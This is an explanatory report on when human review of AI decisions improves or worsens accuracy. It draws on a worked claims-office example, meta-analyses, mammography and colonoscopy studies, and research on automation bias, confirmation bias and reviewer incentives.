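Reviewers' corrections are the easiest information to collect about a live system, but they are a misleading measure of its error rate. Like a test set of actively chosen items, the queue overstates the rate, giving 30% when the model's actual rate is 5%. Dividing the 240 errors that clerks fix by all 10,000 claims gives 2.4%, which is too low. The queue contains no information about the 200 errors among the claims that nobody reviewed. There may be more of these errors when a model is confidently wrong, as the classifiers trained on language-model labels often were.

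Researchers call this selective feedback. It also affects a system that adjusts its own threshold. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time at some confidence level, and clerks review five claims at that level. There is a 33% chance that the model will be right on all five. A system that then assumes the model is always right at that level will stop deferring such claims, and will receive no more reviews that could correct its mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the system use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until it has seen enough reviews. Lykouris and Weng reserve a place in the queue for cases worth reviewing mainly for what their labels will teach the model.

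Neither remedy measures the overall error rate, because both still select cases by particular criteria. To measure it, the office needs an audit sample drawn at random from all claims, whatever the model's confidence. People should decide these claims without seeing the model's answer, for the same reason that they should label test data without seeing it.

The audit matters most when the incoming data change. Suppose repair garages adopt a new invoice format, and the model misreads it on 300 claims a day with over 99% confidence. The review queue would look the same, with 300 errors in 1,000 claims and the usual number of corrections, but the errors remaining after review would rise from 274 to 574 a day. An audit of 100 random claims a day would find about 40 errors over five days instead of the usual 25, which is enough to justify an investigation.

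Those 100 audits would replace 100 reviews. If the office stopped reviewing the least risky claims in the queue and 10% of those were wrong, about six more errors would go out each day, though correcting the errors found in the audit would offset some of that increase. After 20 days, the office would have 2,000 audited claims, enough to estimate the error rate to within about one percentage point and to fill in a calibration table like the one above.

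Texas uses both kinds of check when it marks written answers in its state school exams. According to the Texas Education Agency, software scores every answer first, and at least 25% then go to human scorers, whose marks the agency uses to monitor the software. The 25% includes a random sample, answers on which the software has low confidence, and unusual answers, such as those that are off-topic or in another language. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the agency had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the following year.

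Because these groups share one quota, the Texas Education Agency has to decide how to divide it. In its study of the 2024 scoring, the agency considered a change that would send fewer low-confidence answers to people. It could then keep the total sent to people at 25% by either raising the confidence threshold or enlarging the random sample. With a higher threshold, reviewers would probably correct more wrong marks that year, while a larger random sample would give a better estimate of how many wrong marks the software gives with high confidence.

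## When adding a reviewer raises accuracy and when it lowers it

Whether a reviewer raises or lowers a system's accuracy depends on how often the system is wrong, what share of its errors the reviewer catches, and what share of its correct outputs the reviewer overrides.

### The gain from a review

For a yes-or-no decision such as "pay" or "refuse", let e be the share of the system's answers that are wrong, with c and f again standing for the catch rate and the false override rate. The reviewer fixes a share e × c of all the answers and spoils a share (1 − e) × f, so:

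change in accuracy = e × c − (1 − e) × f

A fairly weak reviewer might have a catch rate of 30% and a false override rate of 1%. If the model is wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer fixes 1.5% of all answers and spoils 0.95%, a gain of 0.55 percentage points. If the developers then cut the model's error rate to 1%, the same reviewer fixes 0.3% and spoils 0.99%, a loss of 0.69 points. The table shows the results when clerks with these rates review all 10,000 of the claims office's daily claims.

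| Model's error rate | Errors before review | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Errors after review | Overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 790 | 77% |
| 5% | 500 | 150 | 95 | 445 | 61% |
| 3% | 300 | 90 | 97 | 307 | 48% |
| 1% | 100 | 30 | 99 | 169 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3 | 100 | 107 | 3% |

The break-even error rate is f / (c + f), or 3.2% here. If an office improves its model so that the error rate falls below this and keeps the same review, it will make more mistakes than it would with no review. The clerks will have no way of noticing, because their work feels the same as before.

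The office can use the last column as a simple check on whether review is helping. For a yes-or-no decision, review raises accuracy exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. The office can therefore have someone independently decide a random sample of the overridden claims, without needing to know the catch rate.

The table assumes that reviewers don't change as the model improves, which is doubtful. The errors that remain may be harder to spot, which would lower the catch rate. Clerks may also come to trust the model and override it less, so they would catch fewer errors but also overturn fewer right answers. To break even at a 1% error rate with a 30% catch rate, they would have to overturn no more than one in 330 of the model's right answers.

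Sending the reviewer only the 1,000 claims with the lowest confidence can turn the loss of 69 into a small gain. Suppose those claims contain 60 of the improved model's 100 daily errors. The weak reviewer would fix 18 of those errors and make about 9 right answers wrong.

Even a reviewer with a high catch rate can still lower accuracy. Suppose a clerk ignores the model and decides 90% of claims correctly, whether or not the model got them right. This clerk has a 90% catch rate and a 10% false override rate, and will lower the accuracy of a 95% accurate model to 90%. Review lowers accuracy only when the reviewer overturns more right answers than wrong ones. A rubber stamp therefore can't lower it, though it wastes money and gives false reassurance.

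### What experiments show on average

Experiments suggest that people often do this when the AI is better at the task than they are. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so most resembled human review.

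The experiments used different measures, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction for small samples. If unaided people average 70 points on a test and the standard deviation is 10, a g of 0.5 means that people with AI average 75.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation), with a g of 0.64, or 6.4 points on the same imaginary test. But they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so there was no synergy on average.

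The average combines gains and losses. The human-AI combination outperformed both people and the AI alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

In one experiment, adding people to an AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another, even though both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. In classifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and people with the AI 90%.

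The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, so under the gain formula the whole difference comes from how people treated its answers. If every departure from the AI's answer counts as an override, people must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes about birds, and more if they also overturned some right answers. In the hotel task, they must have overturned at least 5.5% of its right answers, and more if they also corrected any wrong ones.

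Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) published enough detail in *Confirmation bias* to estimate both rates. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People first answered on their own, then questioned a language model and could change their answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four. People knew that the model was usually but not always right.

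People working alone were right 55% of the time. After consulting the model they reached 71%, still below the model's 75%. They ended up with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. The overall score implies that they also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. With that catch rate, they would have needed to reject no more than 12.5% to match the model. The catch rate also overstates how well people caught errors on their own, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model's messages during the conversation had included arguments for the right answer.

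These averages don't predict what will happen in any particular office, because results varied enormously across the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis. For synergy, real differences between experiments, rather than sampling error, accounted for 97.7% of the variation (I²). Some of those differences came from the type of task. Tasks that involved choosing between fixed options showed an average loss (g = −0.27), while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a small average gain (g = 0.19) that could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

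The synergy figure may be somewhat too pessimistic. Chance partly determines whether people or the AI score higher in an experiment, so using the higher score as the baseline slightly overstates how well the better one performs. Recchia and colleagues note that the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) caution that most of the experiments predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers.

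### An automated update

Newer experiments don't show the loss disappearing as AI improves. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a meta-analysis of studies of people working with generative AI. AI agents search for, read and combine the studies, and the analysis is updated automatically as new papers appear. The data release of 26 October 2026 covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

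| | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Augmentation: g (results) | 0.64 (370) | 0.53 (1,955) |
| Synergy: g (results) | −0.23 (370) | −0.35 (171) |
| I² for synergy | 97.7% | 93.8% |

Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that people did better with AI, but not whether involving them was better than using the AI alone.

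Vaccaro and colleagues used AI agents to carry out their meta-analysis. They checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check, and had a model from a different developer recheck samples of 30. The model agreed with 90% of the decisions on titles and abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data. But finding no faulty papers among 30 is compatible with up to about 10% of all the papers being faulty, and two models can make the same mistake. Errors in direction would do the most damage. Lower is better for completion times and error rates, so the agents have to reverse the sign, and if they miss a reversal, they record a gain as a loss.

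The overall pattern is still fairly credible. It matches the earlier analysis of different studies, though the same three researchers designed both analyses. It also holds without 8 outliers among the 54 experiments that measured synergy, but g shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. The augmentation figure may be too high, since smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits.

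The evidence on which factors matter is weaker still. Augmentation was larger where the AI was better than people, as in the 2024 results. It was also larger with explanations, which had made no significant difference in 2024. Both augmentation and synergy were higher where people and AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as ideas for experiments because they tested many overlapping factors without correcting for the number of tests.

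### Radiologists who discount good advice

Deference is the best-known failure of reviewers, but they can also give good advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz studied this in *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (2023). *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that the study's 227 radiologists, who examined chest X-rays, gave the AI's predictions less weight than they deserved, a pattern called automation neglect. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance, according to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026).

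A reviewer who gives good advice too little weight can lose its benefit. Suppose a clerk has read a claim and thinks there is a 20% chance that the office should refuse it, or odds of 1 to 4. The model marks it "refuse". If the model gives this answer nine times as often for claims that deserve refusal as for claims that don't, and its evidence is independent of the clerk's, the odds become 9 to 4, or a 69% chance. A clerk who gives the model half its proper weight multiplies the odds by only three (the square root of nine). The odds are then 3 to 4, or a 43% chance, so the clerk pays the claim.

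Such a clerk is exercising independent judgement, and a supervisor who feared rubber-stamping would probably be pleased to see the override. Yet with a good model, most overrides of this kind will be wrong. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical will raise the catch rate, but it may raise the false override rate as well, and the false override rate applies to far more answers. (The opposite error is just as real, since experienced mammography readers can follow a wrong suggestion.)

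It is hard to tell from reviewers' behaviour alone which way they err. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* follows radiologists who used an AI system for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, in ordinary clinical work. Their disagreements with the AI fell sharply at first, then levelled off. This could mean they had learned when the system was right, or that they had stopped questioning it.

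### Breast screening in Sweden

The best field evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial compared this with using AI to decide how many radiologists would read each one. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the work was divided between the AI and the radiologists.

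Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other group, the AI first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. About a tenth of examinations fell at each score, so roughly nine in ten had a single reader.

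Radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the marks were hidden at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their own reading. They were also told to call back every woman in the riskiest 1% for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They could take difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. A radiologist read every mammogram, and people made every decision to call a woman back.

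| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The AI group had 44% fewer readings and 29% more cancers found. It also had 83 more women called back, but 76 more cancers were found, so there were only seven more false alarms.

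The rate of cancers that appear between screenings is a stricter test than the number detected at screening, because a programme could detect more cancers by finding slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm. A cancer that appears between screenings is one that screening failed to find in time. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a final rate for these cancers of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

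That is 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had planned to call the AI arrangement no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and the result met that criterion. It does not establish a reduction, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces it under the words "Fewer missed cancer cases".

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. The difference comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer found later, so it would overstate the benefit of AI if many of the extra cancers were harmless. It is somewhat reassuring that most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the lowest-grade growths, which are the most likely to be harmless,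 did not increase.

MASAI compared whole workflows that differed in the number of readers, the risk scores, the marks and the instruction about the riskiest 1%. No group had the AI deciding alone, or a single radiologist reading without AI. The trial therefore can't show what the radiologists added to the AI, or how much of the benefit came from the marks rather than from giving the riskiest mammograms a second reader. It does show that radiologists with AI can do at least as well as two radiologists without it, in a little over half as many readings. England is now running a larger trial, which is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

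### Breast screening in Germany

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists still read every examination. Each could choose to use software that tagged some examinations "normal" in the worklist, and an examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of the two used the software.

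The software had a second function, called the safety net, in which the AI in effect reviewed the radiologist. The radiologist first judged the mammogram without any marks. If the radiologist saw nothing suspicious but the AI rated the images highly suspicious, the software showed an alert marking where to look, which the radiologist could accept or reject. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 women being called back and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the second radiologist might have noticed some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts also pointed to cancers.

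After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the 5.7 found without it. Radiologists called back 37.4 women per 1,000 when using AI and 38.3 when not.

The adjustment matters because the study did not assign examinations at random. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Before adjustment, 44.5 per 1,000 women in the AI group were called back, compared with 38.4 in the other group. The claim that AI found more cancers without more callbacks therefore depends on the statistical model. Eisemann and colleagues tested the model in several ways and got similar results, but their team included staff of Vara, the company that makes the software. A randomised trial such as MASAI gives stronger evidence.

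Unlike MASAI, PRAIM includes a count of what happened when radiologists overruled the AI. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations "normal". Radiologists called back 1,905 of these women, and 20 of them had cancer. Only about 1% of the overrides were right, so this part of the review did badly on accuracy. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" examinations. Readings would have fallen by 57%, and callbacks would have been 15% below the control group's. The AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, compared with the actual 17.6%.

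### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Accuracy counts a needless callback and a missed cancer as one error each, but few people would conclude from this result that the radiologists should not have called back those 20 women. Reading the "normal" examinations meant calling back about 94 healthy women for each cancer found. At the average of 39 seconds per examination, a single reading of them all would take about 84 hours per cancer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless callback, and on what else the radiologists could do with the time.

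The gain formula can account for this by weighting each kind of error by the harm it causes. With a 1% error rate and the weak reviewer from the first table, review lowers accuracy but still reduces total harm if the average error it corrects is more than 3.3 times as harmful as the average error it introduces.

The same reasoning applies to rare disasters. Suppose the model makes one catastrophic error a day and is otherwise always right. Reviewing all 10,000 claims at $5 each costs $50,000, and mistakenly overturning 1% of the right answers at $200 each costs another $20,000. If review has a 30% chance of catching the error, it pays for itself only if the error would cost more than about $233,000. Even then, 70% of these errors would get through. If the worst errors are very large payments, the office would do better to cap what the model can pay and have a senior clerk decide everything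 above the cap.

Reviewing every claim to guard against days when the model breaks down can add more errors than it prevents. Suppose the model's error rate is 1% on 245 working days a year and 15% on the other five. The weak reviewer would prevent about 1,800 errors on the five bad days but add about 17,000 on the rest. A daily audit of 100 random claims would find about 15 errors on a bad day instead of the usual one, so the office could start full review that afternoon and stop it when the model recovers.

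Appeals are another reason for keeping people involved, because claimants who contest a refusal are more likely than others to have been wronged. If 20% of contested refusals are wrong, then under the formula the weak reviewer would correct 60 of every 1,000 and wrongly reverse only 8. The claimant may also bring new evidence, which should raise the catch rate. But appeals can't replace other checks. Some people who are wrongly refused will not know it or will lack the time to complain, and people who receive a payment in error have little reason to appeal.

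Accountability is the hardest purpose to measure. People affected by a decision want somebody to answer for it, and the reviewer who signs it seems to be that person. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that full automation is sometimes impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons, and that improving on people alone is then a reasonable goal. But a clerk who has 30 seconds for each claim and no access to the file can't fairly answer for the result. Baum and Laux's condition for oversight is that the person has the preparation and the means to intervene, which is a sensible condition for blame as well. Where clerks lack them, the manager who chose the model, set the threshold and saw the audit results is in a better position to answer for the model's errors, whether or not a clerk signs each claim.

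## Why reviewers stop checking

Clerks who have the claim file, enough time and the right training still approve wrong answers from the model. Some have stopped checking, and others notice only the evidence that supports the model's answer. A clerk may also suspect an error but approve the answer anyway because disagreeing is risky or slow. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

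### Reasonable trust and deference

Agreeing with a good model is often sensible. Suppose the model is right on 95% of claims, so the odds that its answer is wrong are 1 to 19 before a clerk opens the file. The clerk then notices an unusual repair bill, of a kind ten times as common among the model's wrong answers as among its right ones. The odds of an error rise to 10 to 19, or a 34% chance, so approving the answer is still reasonable. If the clerk instead finds a letter of a kind 100 times as common among wrong answers, the odds rise to 100 to 19, or an 84% chance, and the clerk should override the model.

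A clerk who approves the claim despite the letter, or never opens the file, is deferring to the model. Skipping a file can be reasonable when the risk of an error is too low to justify a review, but the office has already decided that the claims in the queue are worth reviewing.

Reviewers whose trust depends on the evidence will have a catch rate above their false override rate.

### Attention and automation bias

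Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong suggestions (errors of commission) and to miss things the system failed to flag (errors of omission).

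Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias both depend largely on where people direct their attention. They found both failures in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on errors of commission in medicine. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

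| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Five people are too few to estimate precisely how much long experience helps.

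However, the radiologists did not always follow the suggestions. The inexperienced group chose the wrong category about 20% of the time when the suggestion was right, and corrected only about 20% of the wrong suggestions. If these averages hold for the 40 test mammograms, that group was right on about 62% of them, while copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. The very experienced group scored about 71%. Deferring less would have helped the inexperienced radiologists only if they had also become better at telling which suggestions were wrong.

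The experiment had no unaided readings, so part of the drop could reflect harder mammograms among the 12. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that an error rate of 30% is far higher than in systems that hospitals use. The drop in practice could be smaller, or it could be larger because people who see fewer errors may trust the system more.

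*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared readers' performance with and without AI to study errors of omission, in which people miss what the AI fails to flag. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median reader recognised 71% of these (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these images when readers had AI.

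The same readers handled the AI's false alarms better than expected. On 14 cancer-free mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the median share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Everyone read without AI first, so part of both changes could be due to readers generally calling back fewer women in the second session. Even so, these readers seem to have checked the AI's marks but been reassured when there were none.

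Directing attention is also how such systems help. RSNA (2025) reported another eye-tracking study in which AI made radiologists more accurate and led them to focus more on suspicious areas. That may leave less attention for the rest of the image, which matters when the cancer is somewhere the AI didn't mark.

Experience may protect people better on some tasks than on others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%. Very experienced readers stayed at 63%. With only 30 readings per group, this doesn't overturn Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about experts. But it suggests that deference isn't inevitable, as does the fact that radiologists in the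 German screening programme often overruled the AI's "normal" tags.

People can also be misled by advice they think comes from another person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice but were told it came from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Telling a clerk that a suggestion came from a senior colleague instead of a model might therefore make little difference.

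There is strong evidence that automation bias exists, because it appears in many experiments, in different professions, and in comparisons with unaided work. Its size in everyday practice is much less certain, because the experiments on mammogram reading included far more AI errors than readers would normally see.

### Rare errors and reliable systems

People are more likely to miss what they seldom find. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to checking luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

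In Pesenti and colleagues' galaxy experiment, people did worse on the more common class, perhaps because they expected a fairly even mix. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct answers in a row has good reason to expect another. So reviewers of an accurate model probably behave more like the people searching for tools, although reading a claim is a different task from searching an image.

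A better model can also lead people to put in less effort. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 CVs and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and were less accurate than those with the worse one. They were also more likely to select the recommended candidate automatically.

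The recruiter may reasonably spend less time checking advice that is usually right, since this saves effort on every CV, but the employer may be worse off. Suppose the claims office's clerks review all 10,000 daily claims and catch 60% of the model's 500 errors, leaving 200. If the developers then cut the model's errors to 300 but the clerks relax and catch only 20% of them, 240 errors will remain, plus any the clerks introduce by changing correct answers.

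The effect of rare targets on visual search is well established in the laboratory. The recruiter experiment supports the idea that reliable AI makes reviewers less careful, but it covers only one task. It doesn't show how good a model must be before reviewers check less carefully, or whether they start checking carefully again when errors become common again.

### Explanations that persuade

Many systems give reasons for their answers so that people can check them, but reasons can also make people more willing to agree. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 228 evaluators who screened 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendations, and others saw the recommendations with written reasons. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed recommendations with reasons 12 percentage points more often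 than those without. The reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria.

This shows that reasons increased agreement, but not necessarily error. Subjective criteria have no answer key, so some of the extra agreement may have come from good arguments. The result is still a warning for reviewers, because written justifications had the most influence where evaluators had the least to check them against.

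Other kinds of explanation may reduce deference. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation*, six radiologists read 200 mammograms, including some on which the AI was set to give a conflicting answer. They showed automation bias in 36.1% of those cases when the AI gave no explanation, and in about 17% when a map highlighted the parts of the image behind its answer.

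Sánchez offers a possible reason for the contrast. A radiologist can easily check a marked area by looking at it, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a clerk reviewing a refusal should benefit more from a link to the policy clause the model relied on than from a paragraph defending the refusal.

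Knowing that language models make mistakes does not seem to be enough to catch them. In a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in AI worked through six written cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either ordinary suggestions from a language model or suggestions with serious errors planted in three cases. Those who saw the errors reasoned less accurately. Because every doctor had the training, the trial couldn't test whether it reduced the errors' effect on their reasoning.

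Doctors don't always accept a model's reasoning, though. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult written cases and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why access helped so little. Doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model the wrong questions.

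### Research that confirms the first answer

A reviewer who spends time on a case may still not be testing the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-option questions on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. As in the first experiment, the model was right on 75% of the questions, and the freelancers knew it could be wrong.

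People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A person who verifies a few of the claims in a long answer may become more confident in its conclusion, even though the conclusion doesn't follow from those claims. In their Lojban example, a reviewer might confirm the translation of "at the funeral" but learn nothing about the word for crying, which the answer depends on.

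Some of the confidence was reasonable. People moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so their research was somewhat informative. But after about 16 hours of research each, they averaged 73% or 74% accuracy, no better than the model. The 39 participants who could earn a $15 bonus for every correct answer still became more confident in wrong answers.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answers and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer first may pull the scores of both strong and weak researchers towards the model's accuracy, but a group of ten is too small to establish this.

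Reviewers can also keep a mistaken belief in an AI after seeing the outcomes of their decisions. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors decided whether to treat 60 imaginary patients with an unproven drug for an invented disease, and saw each outcome immediately after deciding. A supposed AI labelled half the patients highly sensitive to the drug and the other half less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

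The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but on average the doctors rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest.

The doctors' choices made the labels look true. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, because the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug more often. A doctor who compared the two groups' recoveries without accounting for the difference in treatment would have concluded that the AI was right.

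That can't explain the second experiment, in which 118 doctors tested a useless drug. 70% of patients recovered with or without it, so both groups recovered equally often. The doctors still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating was zero. Vinas and colleagues suggest that when a doctor treats often and recoveries are common, treatment and recovery often occur together, and the doctor mistakes this for an effect of the drug.

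They accept that the doctors may have been deferring sensibly. The disease was unfamiliar, nobody had told them whether the AI had been validated, and medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. A doctor who assumed that the labels rested on thousands of patients could reasonably give 60 new patients little weight. This defence justifies the difference between the groups better than it justifies the high ratings of a drug that did nothing.

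Claims clerks have even less chance to learn from outcomes. The doctors saw the result of every decision, whereas a clerk who approves a wrong refusal may hear about it only if the claimant appeals. The model's record will therefore look better to the clerk than it is.

### Loss of skill

Reviewers can catch errors only if they can still judge a case without the model. The most discussed evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on a live video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

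The decline may not be a loss of skill. Margondai and colleagues summarise the published objections:

- The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find.
- The study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.
- It covered only 19 doctors.
- The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

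Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may still have been able to recognise an adenoma but become less watchful without the prompts they were used to. Three months of data can't show whether they would recover. Sánchez searched for other direct evidence of skill loss in medicine, found none, and treats the study as an early signal.

Research on pilots gives a better idea of which skills may fade. Margondai and colleagues cite Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that automation left manual flying skills largely intact but weakened pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A reviewer's work is closer to these tasks than to manual flying. By analogy, a claims clerk might still know how to calculate a payment but be slower to notice that the model had applied the wrong policy. This is plausible, but nobody has shown it.

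### Incentives to agree

Some reviewers stop checking because of how their employer measures and rewards them. A quota, for example, can in effect penalise a reviewer for finding errors. Suppose a clerk must finish 80 claims in an eight-hour day. Checking a claim takes six minutes, and overriding the model takes another 14 because the clerk has to write a justification. A clerk who checks all 80 and overrides the four wrong ones will need 536 minutes, 56 more than the day contains. Skimming 12 of the claims in a minute each would save an hour, enough to finish on time.

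Blame can have the same effect on a clerk who has checked carefully. If a wrong approval brings a units of blame and a wrong override brings b units, a clerk who wants to minimise blame will override only when the probability of an error is above b / (a + b). With equal blame, the threshold is 50%. If the office holds clerks responsible for bad overrides but attributes most bad approvals to the model, b might be nine times a, and the threshold would be 90%. The clerk who found the letter and put the chance of an error at 84% would then approve the claim. More training in spotting errors wouldn't help, because the clerk already thinks an error is likely.

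The law doesn't necessarily favour agreeing with the AI. Sánchez notes that a doctor could be liable for following a wrong recommendation, and also for rejecting a right one and so ignoring available information. Patients in England have begun to make negligence claims that name AI as a possible factor, but it isn't yet clear whether following or rejecting its recommendations will be legally safer for doctors. An employer's rules may therefore influence a reviewer's daily decisions more than the law does.

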